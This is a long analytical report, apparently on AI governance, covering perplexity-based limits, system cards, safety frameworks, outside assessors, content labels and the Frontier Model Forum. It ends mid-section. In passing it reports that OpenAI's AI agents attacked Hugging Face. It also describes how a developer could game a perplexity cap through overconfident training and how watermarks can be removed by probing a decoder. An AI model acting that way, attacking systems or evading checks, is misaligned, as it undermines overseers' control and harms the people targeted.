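Perplexity scores are hard to compare partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 100-character passage, giving each a total loss of 40. If one company's software splits the passage into 20 tokens and the other's into 25, the first model has an average loss of 2.0 per token and a perplexity of about 7.4, while the second has an average loss of 1.6 and a perplexity of about 5.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.4 for both.

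The companies would also need to use the same text, and neither could have trained on it. OpenAI can use its private code for its own tests, but Anthropic could run the same test only if OpenAI showed it that code. An outside assessor could keep a sample secret and test every company's models on it, much as AISI does with its network attack.

### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan first objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. The figures for OpenAI's own models illustrate this. The capability scores in the table come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

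| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss as one another, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

A cap on perplexity could still slow progress without stopping it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* analysed 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the 13.3-point rate for the best downloadable models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Companies would put more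 money into other methods if pretraining were capped, and progress at a fixed perplexity might then speed up.

Kaplan also objects to that shift because more reinforcement learning could increase the risk that models pursue something their developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks, called environments, for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply.

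Kaplan also objects that companies could easily game the limit. They might change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making it weaker, at almost no cost, according to the report. Most benchmarks have the opposite problem, because developers try to inflate their scores. Ivanov gives a deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, though it could be as capable as any other model.

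A more realistic trick might involve confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because a more confident model also has to be sufficiently more accurate. Consider two models that answer yes-or-no questions:

| | Cautious model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives its chosen answer | 75% | 99.9% |
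| How often that answer is right | 80% | 90% |
| Perplexity | 1.66 | 2.00 |

The overconfident model is right more often, but its perplexity is about the same as a coin toss's. A company that wanted to stay under a limit could try to make its model overconfident in this way and correct it later. An assessor with full access could probably detect such a crude change, but might struggle to tell a slight one from a legitimate difference in training.

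Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had already allowed for other measurements, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Kaplan also suggests that auditors inside the companies check the numbers for models that outsiders can't use.

The capability score would need the same care as perplexity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes Epoch AI's original index, which combines about 40 benchmarks. The index gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and fits an S-shaped curve much like METR's, so it can compare models that took different tests. Ho and colleagues warn that the estimates can vary with how the models are evaluated. Anthropic's version also includes internal benchmarks, according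 to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, so another company could publish a score under the same name from a different mix of tests.

The companies would also have to decide where to set the limit on their chosen measure. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. Stronger models have lower perplexity, so a limit set too low could let a dangerous model through, and one set too high could hold back safe models.

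## How disclosure practices spread and how they weaken

Anthropic recently adopted part of OpenAI's disclosure practice in its reply to OpenAI on perplexity. Two older practices, the card published with a new model and the frontier safety framework, have spread much more widely among AI developers.

### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card, a short document to accompany every trained model. It would describe the model's intended uses, its training and test data, and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their examples, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates by age and gender because a single average could have hidden that the program worked badly for one group.

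Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, made the model card the front page of each model in its library. Many developers adopted the format without filling in every section. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of these cards in 2024 and found that developers completed the training section most consistently and most often skipped limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. This is roughly what one would expect, because a frank list of limitations can lead a user to choose someone else's model.

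OpenAI used the name "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card described how outside experts had tried to misuse the model, and how the group that later became METR had tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. But OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, training data or computing power, citing competition and safety. "Model Cards for Model Reporting," the 2019 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, had included a section on training data. Compared with that format, the GPT-4 card added tests for dangerous capabilities but omitted much of the information about where the model came from.

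Anthropic called these documents "model cards" until early 2025, when it switched to "system card" with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google still uses the older name. The contents have converged more than the names, and outside testing is now a regular part of many cards. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 covered areas including deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Apollo Research is a safety organisation that studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its *Scheming research* lists the organisation's July 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 for sabotage and strategic deception.

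Outside tests reported in a system card can still be rushed. METR had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that it could have gotten better performance from the models with more effort, so its scores may have understated what they could do.

### Late and missing cards

In 2025 three leading developers released models without a card, or well before it was ready.

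| Model | Release | Card |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August |

Google said it had not published a card with the March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Either reason might be fair in a particular case, but each company decides for itself which releases need a card, much as implementers of a technical standard judge their own reasons for departing from a SHOULD. A card published three weeks late still informs researchers, but it no longer gives the company a deadline for finishing its safety tests before the public gets the model.

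Companies can also keep publishing system cards after the tests behind them stop. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview included the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing in September 2026.

### What the Transparency Index measures

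The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to score what developers disclose. Companies earn one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, such as revealing their data sources or the computing power they used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes how the method changed. In 2023 the researchers gathered public information on ten companies, scored it and let the companies contest the result. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and fourteen did. Some disclosed information they had never published and set up internal procedures for doing so.

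| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

Much of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 came from a change in which companies were scored. Four of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index, including xAI and DeepSeek, were new, and they averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from 55 to 49. The 2025 index also added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use, so even this six-point drop isn't a clean measure of growing secrecy. Meta's and Mistral's scores fell so far, however, that harder indicators are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

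Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have little incentive to lead. This fits the earlier model of companies' incentives.

The index does not measure how well companies prepare for severe risks. IBM came first with 95, yet METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and had not published a framework for severe AI risks. This is less surprising given that IBM's models are well behind the most capable ones. Still, a company can be open about its data and have no published plan for a dangerous model, or the reverse.

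### How frontier safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the three. All of them require safeguards for both deployment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, though the details differ.

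| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | One scale of AI Safety Levels for the whole model | Four ratings, from low to critical, in each of four risk categories | Critical Capability Levels in each of four areas |
| When to repeat tests during training | After each fourfold increase in effective compute | After each twofold increase | After each sixfold increase, as an aim |
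| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training | Stop developing a model that is still rated critical after safeguards | Pause deployment or development, or use additional protocols |

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. All three companies had nearly the same rule, which was to repeat their tests each time effective compute grew by a set multiple, but they chose different multiples. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, a company that retested after every k-fold increase would do so ln(100)/ln(k) times, rounded down. OpenAI would retest six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

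The vaguest elements were easy to share. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all three companies intended to explore ways of holding themselves accountable, such as oversight by a board or third party. That intention commits them to very little. The list of risks was less stable. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories but removed it in April 2025.

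Twelve companies have published safety frameworks by METR's count, most of them after the Seoul summit commitments of May 2024. Six of the twenty companies that made those commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, still had no framework in METR's list from late 2025. Samsung had published one for AI on its devices. Documents called "safety frameworks" can therefore have quite different purposes, and counting the companies that publish them reveals little about how many would stop a dangerous model.

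### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

The pause clause was the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original version, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic kept the basic scheme through three revisions, then removed its unilateral commitment to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

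Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive made the same argument to TIME, and Firstpost reports that the company also cited the lack of effective regulation.

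The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is largest for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even users backed by powerful states couldn't cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic's own plan lists ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, attempts to break its own safeguards, and published reports, but doesn't guarantee the resulting level of safety.

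Anthropic now also promises a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a public roadmap of safety goals. These goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic will grade its own progress. So the public can learn more about Anthropic's risks than before, while Anthropic has more freedom in how it responds to them.

Critics focused on that freedom. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises were worth much. The objection has force because a pause clause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its clause for fear of that harm before the situation arose. But Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company would do limited good if its closest rivals caught up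 in a few months. Keeping a promise that its management no longer intended to honor would also have misled the public.

Anthropic's change was the most visible retreat, but competitors had introduced the same reasoning a year earlier. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added that whether it adopted the protocols in its framework might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

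Version 3.0 also contains commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. These commitments could work like one of Cihon's network standards, with each company willing to hold back as long as the others do. But Anthropic can be confident about its rivals only if someone can observe what they do internally.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

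In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him calling this the key step in verifying any agreement to slow down. He said Anthropic would do it unilaterally. Giving access is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than pausing, which may be why Anthropic was prepared to go first. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI within days.

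Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the clearest account of the terms apart from Anthropic's own. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the conditions from the assessors' side.

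| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Company laptops and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts of past runs |
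| What the company may redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Main limit on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to use what employees say | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

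The assessors can say publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR's first OpenAI assessment covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks more like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

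Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. For now, it has adopted the practice of bringing in assessors without giving them the level of access that Altman had pledged.

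Anthropic's written terms look better, but METR's first long report shows how much can still be redacted. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

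Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from that report, a much broader right than the one in its October announcement. The work began on 12 August, before Anthropic announced the newer terms, so METR may have done it under an older agreement. A later report would show whether the narrower categories make much difference. They may not, because information a company regards as a trade secret can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk, according to a person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

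METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers would probably not have learned that from a system card written only by the developer. METR had also reviewed the corresponding section of an earlier Risk Report, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect the changes they had discussed.

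Gyges doubts that any of this is a real check. METR is small, some of its staff have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Payment is another problem. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though METR took no money for its study of Anthropic and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

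A shared format could at least make the arrangements comparable. Transluce plans to report its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. If METR and Apollo did the same, outsiders could easily see which company had refused which kind of access. It is harder to standardise what assessors should check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, so talk of "auditing" them is premature.

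### Imitation or a common cause

OpenAI's pledge on assessors is one of the more plausible examples of one company imitating another. Amodei had publicly asked competitors to follow Anthropic, Altman made his pledge within days, and both spoke of employee-like access. Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's.

But both companies also faced other pressures. News that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face had alarmed the public shortly before, and other incidents followed. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI cited this accord in November without mentioning Altman's pledge. Both companies had also already allowed outside access. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI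 all gave METR access to their most capable internal models early in the year.

Timing can't separate these explanations, because both predict that companies will act close together. Suppose that an observer initially thinks imitation and common pressure equally likely. If OpenAI were imitating Anthropic, the chance of a pledge within days might be 80%, and if both were only responding to the same incidents, it might be 50%. The quick pledge then raises the probability of imitation from 50% to

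0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%.

That is a small change. Unusual shared wording is stronger evidence of imitation. If two companies had a 60% chance of using the same phrase when one was imitating the other and a 20% chance otherwise, and this were independent of the timing, the probability of imitation would rise to about 83%. All these numbers are invented, and in reality a company can imitate a rival while also giving in to pressure from its staff, customers or government.

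It is also hard to tell whether companies took their frameworks from one another. Google DeepMind published its first framework eight months after Anthropic's and four days before the Seoul summit, so it may have been following a competitor or responding to the summit. Several other frameworks appeared around February 2025, the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul. METR introduced the underlying concept in 2023 and advised developers on it, so even close similarities between two frameworks could come from METR. For example, three companies have a rule about repeating tests after a certain increase in effective compute. The rule is too specific for them to have arrived at it by chance, but they could have learned it from one another or from the same advisers.

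## Labels for AI-generated content: a standard whose main purpose is safety

An AI-generated picture without a label still opens on any phone or website, so a company that leaves the label out rarely loses customers. This means that n, the benefit of compatibility in the earlier model, is close to zero. A common format saves social networks some work, because they need only one program to read everyone's labels. But the main benefit goes to people who might otherwise mistake a fake picture for a real one. Labels are therefore a good test of whether a standard can spread when it offers companies little besides safety.

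AI companies mostly use two kinds of label. A Content Credential is a signed record attached to a file, in a format published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, and Google's SynthID is the one that rivals have adopted.

### How a Content Credential works

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street. Under the coalition's technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, OpenAI's software labels the picture roughly as follows:

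1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, for example that an AI model made it.
2. It computes h = H(picture), where H is a hash function like the one in MCP's login, and adds h to the assertions. This ties the record to one particular picture.
3. It writes a claim that refers to the assertions, and signs the claim with OpenAI's private key.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a "manifest" and attaches this to the image file.

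To check the file, a program finds the latest manifest and verifies its signature. It then checks the time stamp, makes sure the signer's credentials haven't been revoked, and checks the assertions and the records of any earlier pictures used in this one. Finally, it recomputes the hash. If someone has changed even one pixel without adding a new manifest, the result no longer matches the recorded hash h, and the check fails. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own manifest. Because signing takes some work, C2PA recommends this only for significant events, such as exporting a finished picture.

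A successful check shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is true. The checker therefore has to decide which signers to trust, much as an MCP application decides which servers' annotations to rely on. If someone deletes the whole manifest, the checker sees an ordinary picture with no sign that it ever had a label.

### How SynthID differs

SynthID puts its mark in the pixels. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that Google DeepMind trained together. The encoder, f, makes tiny changes to an image x, and the decoder, g, tries to tell whether an image has been through the encoder. Training looks for the pair that minimises

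E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here τ is a random everyday change, such as cropping or compression, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed watermarks and the second false alarms. The distance d measures how different the marked image looks from the original, so a larger ε would make the watermark easier to detect but easier to see.

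The decoder gives each image a score, and Google has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as watermarked. Gowal and colleagues tested the version offered to other companies on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of change. They set the threshold so that the false alarm rate, averaged over the harshest version of each change, was 0.1%. The decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks after changes of random strength and 99.72% after the harshest ones. The best competing method found 90.62% and 83.37%. Google was testing its own product, and the tests covered everyday changes, not deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

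Even a 0.1% false alarm rate matters on a large platform when few pictures have the watermark. Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, of which 1,000 have the watermark. The decoder finds nearly all of those, but it also flags about 999 of the others, so about half of its alarms are wrong. If 100,000 of the pictures have the watermark, fewer than 1% of the alarms are wrong. To reduce false alarms, a platform can choose a stricter threshold or check the watermark's hidden 136-bit message, which can indicate where the picture came from.

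Content Credentials are easier to open to everyone than watermarks. Publishing the key that verifies a signature doesn't help a forger, but someone with a watermark decoder can keep adjusting a picture until the decoder no longer finds the mark. Google therefore has a good security reason to control who can use its decoder, although this makes its rivals dependent on Google.

### Which companies adopted the labels

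Microsoft helped found C2PA in February 2021. Google joined its steering committee in February 2024, OpenAI in May, and Amazon and Meta in September. Companies could join before adding C2PA's labels, called Content Credentials, to their products. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) dates the company's first Content Credentials, on images from DALL·E 3, to 2024. Google added them to images from its Nano Banana Pro model in November 2025, as its *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced. In March 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that images and videos from meta.ai apparently had no Content Credentials.

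Google's SynthID watermark has spread to its direct competitors. Nvidia adopted it in 2025, and in May 2026 Google (2026) announced that OpenAI, the Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs would use it too. Apple followed in June. According to MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026), every image from the new version of Apple's generator will have the watermark.

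The terms are mostly private. Gowal and colleagues say only that the external version is "available through partnerships", and OpenAI's announcement mentions a partnership with Google but no price or licence conditions. SecurityBrief reports that Google has released its text watermark as open-source software, so other developers can use it without a deal.

By using Google's watermark, OpenAI avoids the cost of building one that works as well, and it gives up no obvious advantage because a watermark does little to distinguish ChatGPT from Gemini to customers. There is also a small network effect. Google is adding checks for both kinds of label to Search and Chrome, and those checks are more useful when more companies mark their content.

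### From the generator to the viewer

The person with the picture of the flooded street now posts it on a social network. The label can disappear, or fail to reach anyone, at several points.

| Stage | Content Credential | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company creates the picture | Missing if the company doesn't add it | Missing if the company doesn't use it |
| The user takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
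| The user resizes the picture or changes its format | May break or disappear | Usually survives |
| The platform processes the upload | May disappear | Usually survives |
| The platform decides what to display | The platform may read it and show nothing | Useful only if the platform can run the decoder |
| Another user sees the post | May overlook or misunderstand the label | The same |

Indicator has twice tested how often AI-generated images and videos end up labelled, by posting them on five platforms that had promised to label them. In the first audit, published in October 2025, the platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

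For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 files with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. These figures count the labels users could see, so they don't distinguish cases where a platform had deleted the metadata from cases where it had kept the metadata but displayed nothing. Both may be common. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

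The results also depended on the generator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all the OpenAI content, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. If each generator had supplied a third of the files, a platform that labelled everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta would have scored 67%, the same as LinkedIn and Pinterest. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that some of the failures began before the files reached a platform.

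### Objections to labelling

Labels stored as metadata are easy to remove. OpenAI acknowledges this and gives it as the reason for adding SynthID, a watermark that can survive a screenshot but can't hold as much information as a Content Credential. Using both works well against accidental loss but less well against deliberate deception, because a determined person can attack the watermark or use an AI model that never added one.

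Labels may also lead people to trust whatever has no label. If a platform has 200 pictures, half of them AI-generated, and labels 67% of the AI pictures, 33 of the 133 unlabelled pictures are fake, or 25%. At Instagram's labelling rate of 14%, 46% of the unlabelled pictures would be fake. If platforms labelled 95% of AI pictures, only about 5% of the unlabelled ones would be fake, and people would have good reason to trust them. The remaining fakes would then be especially convincing, and many would probably come from people who had avoided the labels on purpose.

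OpenAI's public verification tool declines to draw a conclusion when it finds no label. That is the right behaviour for a tool, but someone scrolling through a social network won't see any such warning. Supporters also want cameras to sign genuine photographs as evidence that they are authentic. This would help news agencies, but for many years honest people with older cameras would have no such evidence for their photographs.

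Signing can also threaten privacy, since a record of who made a picture, and when and where, could endanger a protester or a journalist's source. The risk is smaller for AI-generated images, because the signature identifies the AI company, not the user. But a label can also include a unique identifier, which a company that kept the right logs could presumably link to a user's account. The EU's code of practice on labelling encourages companies to keep sensitive details separate from the AI label, and California generally forbids verification tools from revealing personal information without consent.

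### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, its general law on AI, requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the law, and may face more questions from the authorities, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

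Like standards that use MUST, SHOULD and MAY, the code uses "will" for mandatory measures, "encouraged" for recommended ones and "may" for optional ones, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Signatories will attach digitally signed metadata and add an invisible watermark. They will also keep existing labels, where technically feasible, when their AI systems transform someone else's content. The code doesn't name C2PA, but the IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the metadata requirements. The law firm Freshfields reports that the watermark requirement for text starts at 200 tokens.

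The watermark rules do not set a common standard. Signatories must offer a free way to detect their own marks, and by 2 February 2027 they must make it possible to find the right detector without trying every company's in turn. An earlier draft would have required a watermark that anyone could read. The final code makes this one of several options, so companies can keep their decoders private.

California's law also took effect at the start of August 2026, and the legislature rewrote it within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new version, in force since 30 September. The law now covers any publicly accessible generator of images, video or audio, not just those with more than a million monthly users. Providers must embed a hidden label that is extremely hard to remove and works with widely recognised industry standards.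 They must also offer a free tool for checking the label, but they no longer have to offer users a visible one.

The laws differ most in how they treat social networks. Under the EU's guidelines, a platform that only distributes other people's AI content has no duty to label it, although the Commission strongly encourages labeling. Starting in January 2027, California's 2025 amendment requires large platforms to detect standard provenance data, according to BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*. Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) adds that users will be able to inspect the information on the platform. A platform might meet that requirement by providing a button that few people use.

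### Whether the law supplied the missing incentive

With the earlier model's numbers, a label costs a company 2 more than it brings in, so the company would add one only if it expected a penalty of at least 2. Some companies clearly had enough reason of their own, since OpenAI and Google attached Content Credentials before either law applied. They had also promised the White House in 2023 that they would develop ways to mark AI content. OpenAI's later additions follow the law quite closely:

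| Date | What OpenAI labelled | EU and California law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Images, with Content Credentials | Neither in force |
| 19 May 2026 | Images, with SynthID as well | Both due to apply in August |
| 31 July 2026 | Audio, with SynthID | Both about to apply |
| 5 October 2026 | Text, only in the EU | EU law covers text; California's doesn't |

The law's influence is clearest for text. OpenAI says that it made this change "to comply with the EU AI Act", and it limited the change to the EU, the only one of these two jurisdictions that requires it. The evidence for images is weaker. OpenAI may have added SynthID because the deadlines were coming, but it had been working on watermarks for some time and had other reasons to want one.

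Major companies also signed the EU code. By 18 November, its section for AI providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Amazon (European Commission, 2026). Some signed with reservations. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) warned that a growing number of labels could overwhelm people, and in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) made much the same complaint.

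A legal duty didn't guarantee working tools. In August 2026, shortly after the laws took effect, Indicator looked for public detection tools from thirteen companies and found none at seven of them. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. Some of these companies may have been late. The penalty in California was also modest for a large company. TechInformed reports that it was $5,000 per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million.

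So the law seems to have added an incentive that the standard lacked, but mainly for the companies that generate content. When Indicator tested social networks, they had promised to show labels, but neither jurisdiction required them to. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, concluded from the March audit that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and four of the five platforms had improved without a legal duty. Repeating the audit after January 2027 would better show how much the duty adds, especially on Instagram, where voluntary labelling had not improved.

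## Standards bodies run by the companies, and the risk of shutting out rivals

Governments supplied some of the incentive that the standard for labeling AI-generated content lacked. AI companies can also try to create an incentive by founding a body that writes safety standards and checks whether developers follow them. The Agentic AI Foundation does little of this, since it lets each protocol's maintainers decide its content. The Frontier Model Forum comes closer, and three of its founders spent part of 2026 planning a stronger body. Some rivals objected that the market leaders would write the rules for everyone else.

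### What the Frontier Model Forum can and cannot do

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, an industry association for the safety of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum has published guidance on testing for dangerous capabilities and implementing frontier safety frameworks. It also set up a safety fund of more than $10 million, according to 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), a Chinese news report. Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so the fund could employ about ten of them for one year.

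In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers a prompt that defeats its safeguards, it can warn the others before attackers try it on them. Each member gives up little by sharing a warning and gets warnings in return, so the arrangement resembles one of Cihon's network standards.

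Thorough testing before release is harder to spread this way, because it costs money and can delay a product. The Forum can recommend such tests, but it cannot inspect members, fine them or block their model releases. A company that dislikes a recommendation can ignore it or leave.

### From an essay to a private authority

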